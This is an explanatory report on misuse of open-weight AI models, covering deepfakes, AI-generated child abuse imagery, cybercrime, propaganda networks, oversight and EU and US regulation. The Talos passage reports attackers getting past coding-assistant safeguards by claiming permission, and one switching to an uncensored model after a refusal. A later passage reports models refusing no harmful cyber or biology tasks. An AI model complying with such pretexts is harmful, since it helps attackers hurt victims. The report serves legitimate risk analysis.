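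## What is known about misuse by people running open models

Developers cannot withdraw a model once someone has downloaded it. This protects companies that depend on the model, but it also means that developers cannot ban a fraudster who runs it at home. There is extensive evidence of misuse for sexual images, but much less for cybercrime and influence campaigns.

Misuse here means deliberately using a model to harm other people, for example by making sexual images of them without consent, breaking into their computers or deceiving them on a government's behalf. Running a model with weakened safeguards is not misuse in itself, since a novelist or a security tester may want one. Such versions are easy to find. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 of them on the Hub from January 2024 to March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies.

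### Marginal risk

The harm that people do with open models is not the same as the harm that open release causes. Someone who writes a scam email with Llama could probably have written it with ChatGPT, or by hand. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore focus on marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing it:

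1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without open models, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

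Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

They also judged the marginal risk to be low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open one. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people, because open image models can run on a phone or laptop, users can adapt them to depict a particular person, and no one can recall the copies already in circulation.

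The first judgement dates from February 2024, and it assumes that defenders will keep better tools than attackers. The 25 authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company, all of which benefit from open release, though most of the others work at universities and nonprofits. They also say their steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model, because the steps don't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

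### Why the typical user says little about total harm

Most people who run open models locally seem to be programmers and hobbyists with ordinary computers. This is useful to know, but it says almost nothing about how much harm open models do in total. That depends on a small number of people:

H = N × p × h × m

N is the number of users, p the share who are malicious, h the average harm each malicious user does, and m the share of that harm that would not have happened without open models.

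The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a million people run models locally and 100 of them, or one in ten thousand, are malicious. Suppose also that none of the harm would have happened without those models, so m is 1.

| What the 100 malicious users do | Average harm per malicious user | Total harm | Harm per user of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs small scams | $1,000 | $100,000 | $0.10 |
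| Each breaks into a company | $1 million | $100 million | $100 |
| One causes a catastrophe and the rest fail | $1 billion | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The typical user in every row is a harmless hobbyist, but total harm varies by a factor of a million. Doubling the number of malicious users only doubles the total. Even if 90% of the harm from the catastrophe would have happened anyway, the remaining 10% would be $10 billion.

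Surveys can't show how common misuse is either. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 1,920 respondents said they had used Ollama. If one in ten thousand Ollama users were malicious, there would be only a 17% chance that the survey included one, and that person probably wouldn't admit it. Scans of exposed servers don't reveal intent either, since someone who tells a model to ignore its safety restrictions may just want darker fiction.

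The calculation doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. The last row matters only if someone with an open model could cause one, which depends on what the models can do and who would use them. Money is also a poor measure of some harms, such as the harm to a teenager whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of them.

### Sexual images of real people

The best evidence of misuse concerns images, partly because people share the tools in public. An adapter can make an open image generator depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that by December 2024 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity", which uploaders use for models meant to depict identifiable people. Four in five were LoRAs, a common type of adapter.

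People had downloaded these variants 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded them. Half had uploaded a single variant, and one had uploaded 975. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since tips for all the variants totaled roughly $1,500.

Many of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 variants had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, and one of these subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers.

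The Oxford researchers also labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image generators, hosted on Civitai and the Hub. They judged from names and descriptions that about 2,080 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Around nine in ten were on Civitai. Flux came out in August 2024, and by that December 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people.

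For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so their study shows which variants people offered and downloaded but not what images people made with them. It's also unclear how many of the images would be sexual. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to avoid the more explicit tags.

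Most people who downloaded an adapter probably ran it on their own computer or a rented machine, where no company filters the results. Closed image generators usually have filters that make such pictures harder to produce.

People made fake sexual images before open models existed. Kapoor and colleagues mention Photoshop and a Telegram bot that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open models made such images more realistic and can learn a particular face. Once someone has made an adapter, people with no skill can use it. The evidence that open models add substantial risk beyond earlier tools is better for these images than for any other kind of misuse.

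### Images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, found 6,310 AI-generated images of this kind in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly higher total for 2025 of 4,586 images, or 1% of all the abuse images the charity recorded that year. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images. Video grew much faster, from 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

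The IWF counts what its analysts find, so the totals can change when they look in different places. Some creators also make large sets of images of the same child, so the number of images does not measure how many victims or offenders there are.

The charity's figures don't identify the models behind the images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making this material. If that is right, most of these images come from open models, although the share could fall if more offenders use commercial "nudifying" apps, which may run on open or closed models.

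### Cybercrime

Investigators can often tell that a cybercriminal used AI but not which model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second step of logging in. Google believed AI had helped to develop the criminals' exploit, the first such case it had seen involving an unknown flaw.

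Google based this on the attackers' code, which had textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. It did not think they had used Gemini, its own model, but could not identify the model they did use. The attackers may have run an open model on their own machines, used one through a hosting service, or paid for a competitor's closed service.

Researchers at Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, collected records that programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had left on criminals' computers. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* that the safeguards of these cloud services did little to stop the attackers. Most of the time, an attacker only had to claim to have permission for the model to comply.

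In one case a model did refuse, and the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. The summary of the findings doesn't include the second model's name or where it ran. It was probably a modified open model, since developers of closed models rarely sell versions without safeguards, but the attacker could just as easily have used it through a website as run it on a laptop.

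This case shows how an open model can add to the risk by giving a blocked attacker an alternative. It seems to have been an exception in the Talos logs, because most attackers didn't need one. But the logs are a skewed sample, because Talos looked for traces left by programs that connect to cloud models and would miss a criminal who used only local ones.

### Influence operations

CopyCop, a Russian network that publishes propaganda on fake news sites, is the clearest case of a state-backed group running open models. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, links the network to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, and to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The company counted more than 300 new sites in 2025, aimed at countries including the United States, France, Canada and Germany.

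The CopyCop network hosted its own models and did not need anything close to the best AI available. Recorded Future identified two uncensored versions of Llama 3, each with 8 billion parameters, that the network was probably using to write articles. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the equipment.

Its operators mainly used the models to rewrite real news from other outlets. They did not always check the results. One article still had the model's closing note at the end, which described the text as a short, clear rewrite.

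Recorded Future considers CopyCop's influence significant compared with other Russian networks', and reports that its stories regularly attract real readers on social media. But it attributes that reach to targeted content, such as deepfake videos and forged documents, and to the influencers who spread it. Most of the machine-written articles seem to have been there to make the sites look genuine. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried one of the network's own invented stories or been mentioned on social media.

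CopyCop could have produced similar articles with a closed model, as long as the provider didn't notice. The open model probably helped mainly with security, because no Western company could read the network's prompts or close its account. It may not have brought the network many more readers.

### Why misuse of closed models is easier to see

Google's report covers misuse of Gemini in far more detail than misuse of open models, because the company can examine what people send to Gemini. It describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known security flaws and test code for exploiting them. It also describes Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and gets back instructions about where to tap. Propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia asked Gemini for help with articles, images and code, though Google had not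 found the results in circulation. OpenAI and Anthropic publish similar reports about their own services.

A reader who compared the number of documented cases might conclude that closed models are misused much more than open ones. But the number of documented cases depends on detection as well as on misuse:

documented cases = malicious users × chance of detection

Suppose 1,000 people misuse closed models and 1,000 misuse open models they run locally. If providers detect and report 20% of the first group, and 1% of the second group come to light in other ways, the public record will show 200 closed-model cases and 10 open-model cases. That is a ratio of 20 to 1, even though the same number of people misused each kind of model.

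Misuse of a local model is discovered only when it leaves traces elsewhere. Victims may find the results, police may seize a computer with the model on it, or the user may make a mistake. CopyCop made at least two mistakes. Besides the leftover note in its article, a site linked to Dougan briefly displayed a public login page for Open WebUI, the chat program for self-hosted models.

Victims often can't tell whether a fake image of them was made with an open model such as Flux, a closed service or Photoshop. Children in Britain can ask the IWF to help remove sexual images of themselves, and since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, up from 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary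 editing software, and some fell below the legal threshold for abuse material.

Hosted use of open models falls somewhere in between, because the host can see abuse but the model's developer can't.

The lack of cases doesn't prove that there is a lot of hidden misuse. If local models had led to a wave of successful attacks on companies, the damage would be visible even if nobody could tell which tool the attackers had used. The bias therefore matters most for crimes that produce few complaints, such as making images for private use, and for the early stages of crimes in which the model only helped with preparation.

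### The gap in cybersecurity skills

How much an open model helps attackers also depends on how it compares with the closed models they could use instead. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with the four months Epoch AI had found for general ability.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so Epoch AI's slightly higher estimate in October doesn't mean the gap had started to grow again.

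Open models that are six months behind the best closed models are still good enough for serious attacks. The developers of the Firefox web browser publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. In an experiment that Epoch AI published on October 29, the open model GLM 5.3 used such fixes to work out how to attack the unrepaired browser. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and they would have needed only one click from a victim.

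Criminals are already automating similar work. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google found a system attacking already patched flaws without human input. People who install updates late are the likely victims of both methods.

Open models may also refuse fewer harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or biology with possible military or terrorist uses. Refusals matter less than they might seem to, since closed models' refusals were easy to get past in the Talos logs. But the provider of a closed model can still suspend an account after the model has complied.

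### Who could do severe harm

Few people own a computer that can run GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3, but an ordinary gaming card is enough to generate articles like CopyCop's or run an image generator. The people who could misuse models in these ways therefore include the millions with ordinary computers. The most demanding cyberattacks require the largest models, so most local users couldn't carry them out.

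Owning the hardware isn't necessary, though. Two servers with eight NVIDIA H200 processors each have enough memory for a 4-bit copy of Kimi K3. If each server rents for $24 an hour, an illustrative price, the pair costs:

2 × $24 × 24 = $1,152 a day

A ransomware gang or an intelligence service can easily afford to rent the hardware to run an open model, and so can many individuals. Paying a host by the token is even cheaper for occasional use. Both options leave another company with records of who the attacker is, unless the attacker uses a stolen identity or a provider that doesn't check its customers' identities.

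Skill may limit misuse more than money does. Biasini found that beginners could use AI to build malicious programs that worked, but not well, and struggled to improve them. Experts got far more out of the same tools. The people most likely to do severe harm with an open model are therefore those with expertise, some money and a reason to avoid closed services. They are a tiny fraction of users, and download counts and surveys provide no information about them.

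Open models don't necessarily make the biggest difference to the most capable attackers. A major intelligence service already has skilled staff and may have other AI systems. The difference could be larger for a competent criminal group that lacks specialists in finding software flaws and can now rent a model to do part of that work.

### Does open release add much?

Google reports that attackers use automated sign-ups, abuse free trials and buy access through middlemen to get anonymous use of premium closed models. People who think open release adds little risk can cite this as evidence, since attackers would have little reason to go to this trouble if free open models served them equally well. New abilities usually appear first in closed models, so defenders get some months to use them before they appear in models anyone can download.

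The case is similar for biological weapons, where the worst outcomes would be far more severe than in most cybercrime. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. Information may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker would still have to do difficult laboratory work. The two studies tested models that are now far out of date, however, so they provide little reassurance about current ones. The SaferAI tests show that GLM-5.2 will attempt such tasks, but not that it would help anyone succeed.

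People who worry about rare, severe misuse reply that one would expect a record of mostly minor cases before a catastrophe. As the illustrative calculation shows, one extreme event can outweigh everything else, so the average case is a poor guide. Release is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can block a dangerous use the same day someone discovers it, but anyone with a copy of an open model can continue to use it that way.

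Open models add almost nothing to what attackers can do while closed models are easy to misuse, but they add a great deal once closed developers succeed in keeping attackers out. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that strong open models have made the debate over access to Mythos, a powerful closed model from Anthropic, pointless. If that is right, it undermines the claim that open release adds little.

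Much depends on whether defenders can use the lag of about six months between closed and open models. In cybersecurity they often can, by using the stronger closed models to find and repair flaws first. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports the British institute's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. Hospitals and small companies that take a year to install updates would gain little even from the present lag. A vaccine against a new disease could take longer than six months to develop and distribute, and a woman cannot protect herself with a software update once someone has trained an adapter to reproduce her face.

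## Which users oversight can reach

Oversight of open-weight models means being able to see how people use them, set conditions on that use, and stop it. The provider of a closed model can do all of this because every request passes through its servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no single party can do this for every user.

Some parties have one of these abilities without the others. A developer can set conditions in a licence but may never learn who breaks them. A payment company can cut off a website's income without seeing the prompts people type there.

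### Who can act on which users

The table shows what each party can normally see or do. "Nothing" means that the party has no contact with those users.

| Users | Developer | Hub | Repackager | Host or gateway | Cloud company | Payment company | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who run models locally | Can ask for details before a download, then sees nothing | Sees the download and can remove the model's page | Chooses the version they get and can stop offering it | Nothing | Nothing, unless they rent a machine | Nothing, if the model is free | Can punish harm that comes to light |
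| Organisations that self-host | Can set licence terms and sue over breaches | Sees the download, and the account if there is one | Chooses the version, if they use a repackaged copy | Nothing | Sees the account and hours of rented machines, and can close the account | Sees payments for rented machines | Can demand records and set rules for public agencies |
| Hosted users | Can set terms for hosts, but sees requests only if it is the host | Nothing | May supply the host's copy | Sees requests, and can filter them or close accounts | Can cut off the host | Can cut off the host's income | Can give the host orders |
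| Modifiers who publish | Can enforce the licence | Sees the upload and can remove it | Can decline to convert the model | Can decline to offer the model | Sees any rented processors | Can cut off sites and sellers that charge | Can order removal |
| Modifiers who do not publish | Usually nothing | Sees the download of the base model | Nothing | Sees training that runs on its platform | Sees any rented processors | Sees payments for training services | Can demand documents from large commercial modifiers |

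Hosts have by far the most control over users, but nobody has much control over people who run models locally. Almost everything others can do about local users has to happen before or during the download.

When a company modifies a model privately, the platform it uses may still know. According to the Moonshot AI statement that Willison reproduces, Cursor used a Fireworks platform both to train Kimi K2.5 further and to run it, so Fireworks could have known about the modification before the public did.

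The same case shows how weak a licence can be. Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, according to Digital Applied (2026). Two months after Composer 2 came out, it was still unclear whether Cursor was complying.

### Whether controlling hosts is enough

If most people use open models through hosts, governments could regulate the hosts instead of the weights. This argument also assumes that hosts check their users and that people who misuse models use hosts about as often as everyone else does.

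Most text generation with open models is probably hosted. If 5 million people each generated 20,000 tokens a day on their own computers, they would produce 100 billion tokens, or 0.25% of what Fireworks alone reports for customised models. Companies that self-host would add an unknown amount. The split between hosted and local use is much less certain for image generation, because ordinary gaming computers can run popular image models.

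Hosts can check their users, but how well they do so varies. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 listings of image models whose descriptions advertised uses that major model-sharing sites ban or restrict. Two companies that run image models for customers offered 3,930 of these models, and one of those companies offered 3,928 of them.

The two companies did not necessarily allow 3,930 kinds of abuse. The largest categories were sexualised poses (2,738 models) and copyrighted characters (1,775), which may break a site's rules without harming a real person. Across the whole collection, only 935 models, about 4%, were for depicting real people. The companies may also filter the generated images. Still, a host that checked its catalogue strictly would probably not offer thousands of such models.

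Some hosts have acted only after bad publicity. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, once generated images for its visitors through OctoML, a company that used Amazon's servers. OctoML added a filter for sexual images after an investigation by the news site 404 Media, and Civitai warned its users that the filter would probably block harmless pictures too.

Even a strict host may know little about the people behind its accounts. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to two of its closed models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A host can therefore cut off access much more easily than it can tell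 users apart.

The weakest assumption is that people who misuse models use hosted ones as often as other users do. If 95% of users were on hosted models, but misuse were 40 times as common among the rest, hosted users would make up only about a third of those who misuse models.

| | Users | Misusers per 10,000 users | Misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 950,000 | 1 | 95 |
| Not hosted | 50,000 | 40 | 200 |

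Hosts reach 95% of users here but only 32% of misusers. If misuse is r times as common among unhosted users as among hosted ones, the unhosted share of misusers is:

u = 0.05r / (0.05r + 0.95)

This exceeds one half when r is greater than 19. A modest difference in behaviour is enough to produce a ratio of 19 or 40. In the example, about two thirds of misusers prefer a machine that no company can watch, while nearly everyone else prefers to use a host because it is convenient.

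No one has measured the real ratio, and it probably differs by type of misuse. For sexual images of real people, *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied 24,105 AI-generated images and videos posted on one board of the forum 4chan over 41 days. A commercial detection tool attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 67% of the videos to Wan, an open video model. These models are very different from the DeepSeek and Kimi models that dominate hosted traffic.

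The tool can't identify the machines the models ran on, and some of the images may have come from websites that host open models. The board is also only one community. But its members clearly aren't typical users of open models, so a figure for open-model use in general is a poor guide to how many board members a host could stop.

The Russian propaganda network CopyCop ran its own models, while most of the criminals in Cisco's logs used closed cloud services. Controls on hosts would therefore catch some misuse, especially by people without the skill or hardware to run a model themselves, but the share of all users who use hosted models doesn't show how much.

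### How long hardware limits last

Defenders of the host argument can reply that the most dangerous abilities require the largest models, which need data-centre hardware. Few individuals own that hardware, so most people who want to use these models have to go through a host or a cloud company.

This is true of the largest models today, but it protects less than it seems to. A cloud company that rents out a server can usually identify the account and see how long the server runs, but it doesn't normally monitor what the customer does with it. Intelligence services and large companies can also buy their own servers.

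The protection also weakens as smaller models improve. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1,390 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and the largest gaming card has 32. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halves every T months, the time until an equally good model fits on such a card is:

t = T × log₂(1,390 / 32) ≈ 5.4 × T

This takes about 22 months if T is 4 months, and about 43 if T is 8 months. Both values of T are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out working memory. Osman forecasts 18 months for the smaller GLM 5.2. Since that model trailed closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity, its abilities in that area would reach a gaming card about two years after they first appeared in a closed model. Epoch AI's 2025 comparison suggests a shorter delay of 6 to 12 months, but it measured general ability rather than cybersecurity.

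Hardware limits therefore buy defenders time, perhaps one to three years for a particular ability.

But the hardware limit hardly applies to sexual images. Cui and colleagues put the memory needed at 8 gigabytes for SDXL, a widely used version of Stable Diffusion, and at 24 gigabytes for the video model Wan 2.1. Many gaming computers can run SDXL, and the most expensive ones can also run Wan 2.1.

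### Gates, removals and payment pressure

Developers can gate a model by setting conditions for downloading it, but few downloads involve a gate. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined, those that required people to accept conditions made up 2.4% of downloads in 2025, and those that also asked for information about the user made up another 1.2%. Developers therefore had a chance to learn who was downloading their models in about one in 28 downloads. A gate also covers only the developer's own page, not copies that repackagers publish elsewhere.

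Sites that share models can remove them. The largest known removal began in May 2025, when Civitai announced a ban on models that depict real people. According to 404 Media, it did so under pressure from payment processors. The Oxford Internet Institute, whose researchers had counted about 35,000 such models, expected Civitai to remove them all.

Payment companies thus achieved what years of criticism had not, because Civitai needed to take payments. They have much less leverage over the people who upload the models, most of whom earn little or nothing from them. They can reach sellers more easily. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 43% of the links to outside services led to sites where people pay for content, and one group behind 668 of the models advertised 914 completed commissions.

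Users soon re-uploaded many of Civitai's banned models to the Hub as part of an organised effort to preserve them. 404 Media found more than 5,000 there, or at least one in seven if Civitai removed about 35,000. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some models that broke its rules stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

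Two studies measured how many models on an archive site were no longer available on the sites where they first appeared. Wang and colleagues found 997 of 8,318 (12%), while Cui and colleagues found 63%.

The samples explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues searched the archive for every kind of restricted model, including many that their original sites still allow. Cui and colleagues looked at sexual models that members of the 4chan board had shared. Most of these depicted particular people, which Civitai had banned. Cui and colleagues also counted any model that its original site had deleted at least once, even if it later returned.

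Neither figure measures the share of removed models that reappear, which would require listing everything a site had removed and searching for each model elsewhere. The studies also can't show whether removals reduced use. A removed model that survives on a little-known archive may get far fewer downloads than it did on Civitai, in which case the removal still helped.

Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication, since deleting them later works poorly. This advice is sound for adapters that openly advertise a real person's likeness, but harder to apply to general tools. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics reported that seven of nine image-editing models on the Hub had produced fake nudes, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). People also use such models to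 edit ordinary photographs, so Hugging Face would have to weigh the abuse against much harmless use.

### What EU law asks of modifiers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that when a developer uploads a model to a repository, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository. Hugging Face therefore doesn't have a provider's duties for every model on the Hub.

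As a rough guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Providers of freely licensed models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify, a licence must let people use, modify and share the model, and the only conditions it can set are attribution and passing the model on under similar terms. A licence such as Gemma's, which forbids certain uses, would probably not qualify. Gated models can still be exempt, because developers may verify users'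 identities for safety reasons as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must test for serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, even if they publish the weights.

A company that builds an open model into a product usually has duties for the product but not for the model. But if the model's original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the company that brings the product to the EU also counts as the model's provider.

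People who modify a model become providers only if they change it significantly. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If b is the original's share of all the computing behind the final model, the modifier passes the threshold when:

(1 − b) / b > 1/3

This is equivalent to b being below three quarters. According to a Cursor employee, b was about a quarter for Cursor's Composer 2, which would put Cursor's own training at about nine times the threshold.

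Cursor might still argue that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor trained it only on code, and quotes a co-founder as saying, "It won't be able to write poems." The Commission accepts that, in exceptional cases, a model may fall outside the rules if it can do only a narrow range of tasks. If Composer 2 counts as general-purpose, Cursor's basic duties would cover only its own changes and training data.

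The stricter rules for systemic risk might also apply. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token, and Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on more than about 13 trillion tokens, the combined computing by Moonshot and Cursor would exceed 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators would decide whether to add the two together, since the guidelines call for case-by-case judgement and are not legally binding.

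Hardly anyone else who modifies open models comes close to the threshold. For the smallest general-purpose model, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² calculations, a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 million tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ calculations, or 1/46,000 of the threshold. Even continued pretraining of the same model on 10 billion tokens takes only about 1/70 of it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, because most developers can build on existing models without extra paperwork.

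But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to danger. Someone can remove a model's safeguards or train it to reproduce a person's face using a tiny fraction of the threshold amount. The guidelines mention a change in systemic risk as a reason to treat a modifier as a provider, but almost all such changes would fall below the threshold. Hobbyists who share models for free may be outside the rules, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

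Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An order to withdraw an open model would stop official distribution in the EU but not delete existing copies.

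A newer amendment to the EU's AI Act targets misuse more directly. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems for making child abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In Britain, creating sexual deepfakes of people without their consent was about to become illegal at the end of 2025, but no law explicitly banned distributing the tools for making them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The EU ban is too recent to have produced results, but it gives regulators a reason to act against small adapters that the computing threshold does not cover.

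### The 2026 debate in Washington

In July 2024 the Biden administration concluded that open models did not need restrictions at that time, according to Fortune (2024). The question of restrictions returned in 2026, mainly because of competition from China.

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. The resulting framework exempted open-weight models, though officials told companies in August that they might include these models (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). The framework also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

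Officials separately debated restricting Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that Kimi's success had revived efforts to ban them. According to The Decoder's summary, the New York Times named three senior officials in the debate, including the treasury and commerce secretaries. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a rule barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers.

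Mozilla says Washington "debated a ban and declined it." The Decoder reports that the administration backed off only "for now," after objections from Silicon Valley. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the trade blacklist but was moving towards narrower measures, such as limits on what public agencies may buy. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* likewise reports that the White House preferred to ban particular models.

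People who favour restrictions argue that publication is the last point at which anyone has full control of a model. After that, Cui and colleagues write, "no single entity can prevent or monitor downstream misuse". Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, worries that users can often remove a model's safeguards easily and that open models are only months behind in cybersecurity. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, so that the world doesn't depend on Chinese ones. This could improve the models ordinary companies choose, but would do little about people who deliberately choose a model without safeguards.

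Opponents of restrictions emphasise competition and independence. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) calls for "giving Americans greater control over the technology they rely on" and compares open models to the open-source software that American companies and the military already use. According to Axios, other opponents fear that a ban on Chinese models would entrench the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder points out that most of the companies behind the letter have a business interest in open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to them. OpenAI also signed the letter, although a ban might have helped the company.

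There are also legal objections. It is unclear whether American law treats weights as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

How well a ban would work depends on its purpose. American companies spend most of their open-model budgets on Chinese models, and much of that use runs through hosts and clouds that the government can regulate. A ban could therefore reduce their dependence on Chinese developers fairly quickly, while raising their bills. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because people who already have copies could keep running them and developers abroad could keep publishing new models.
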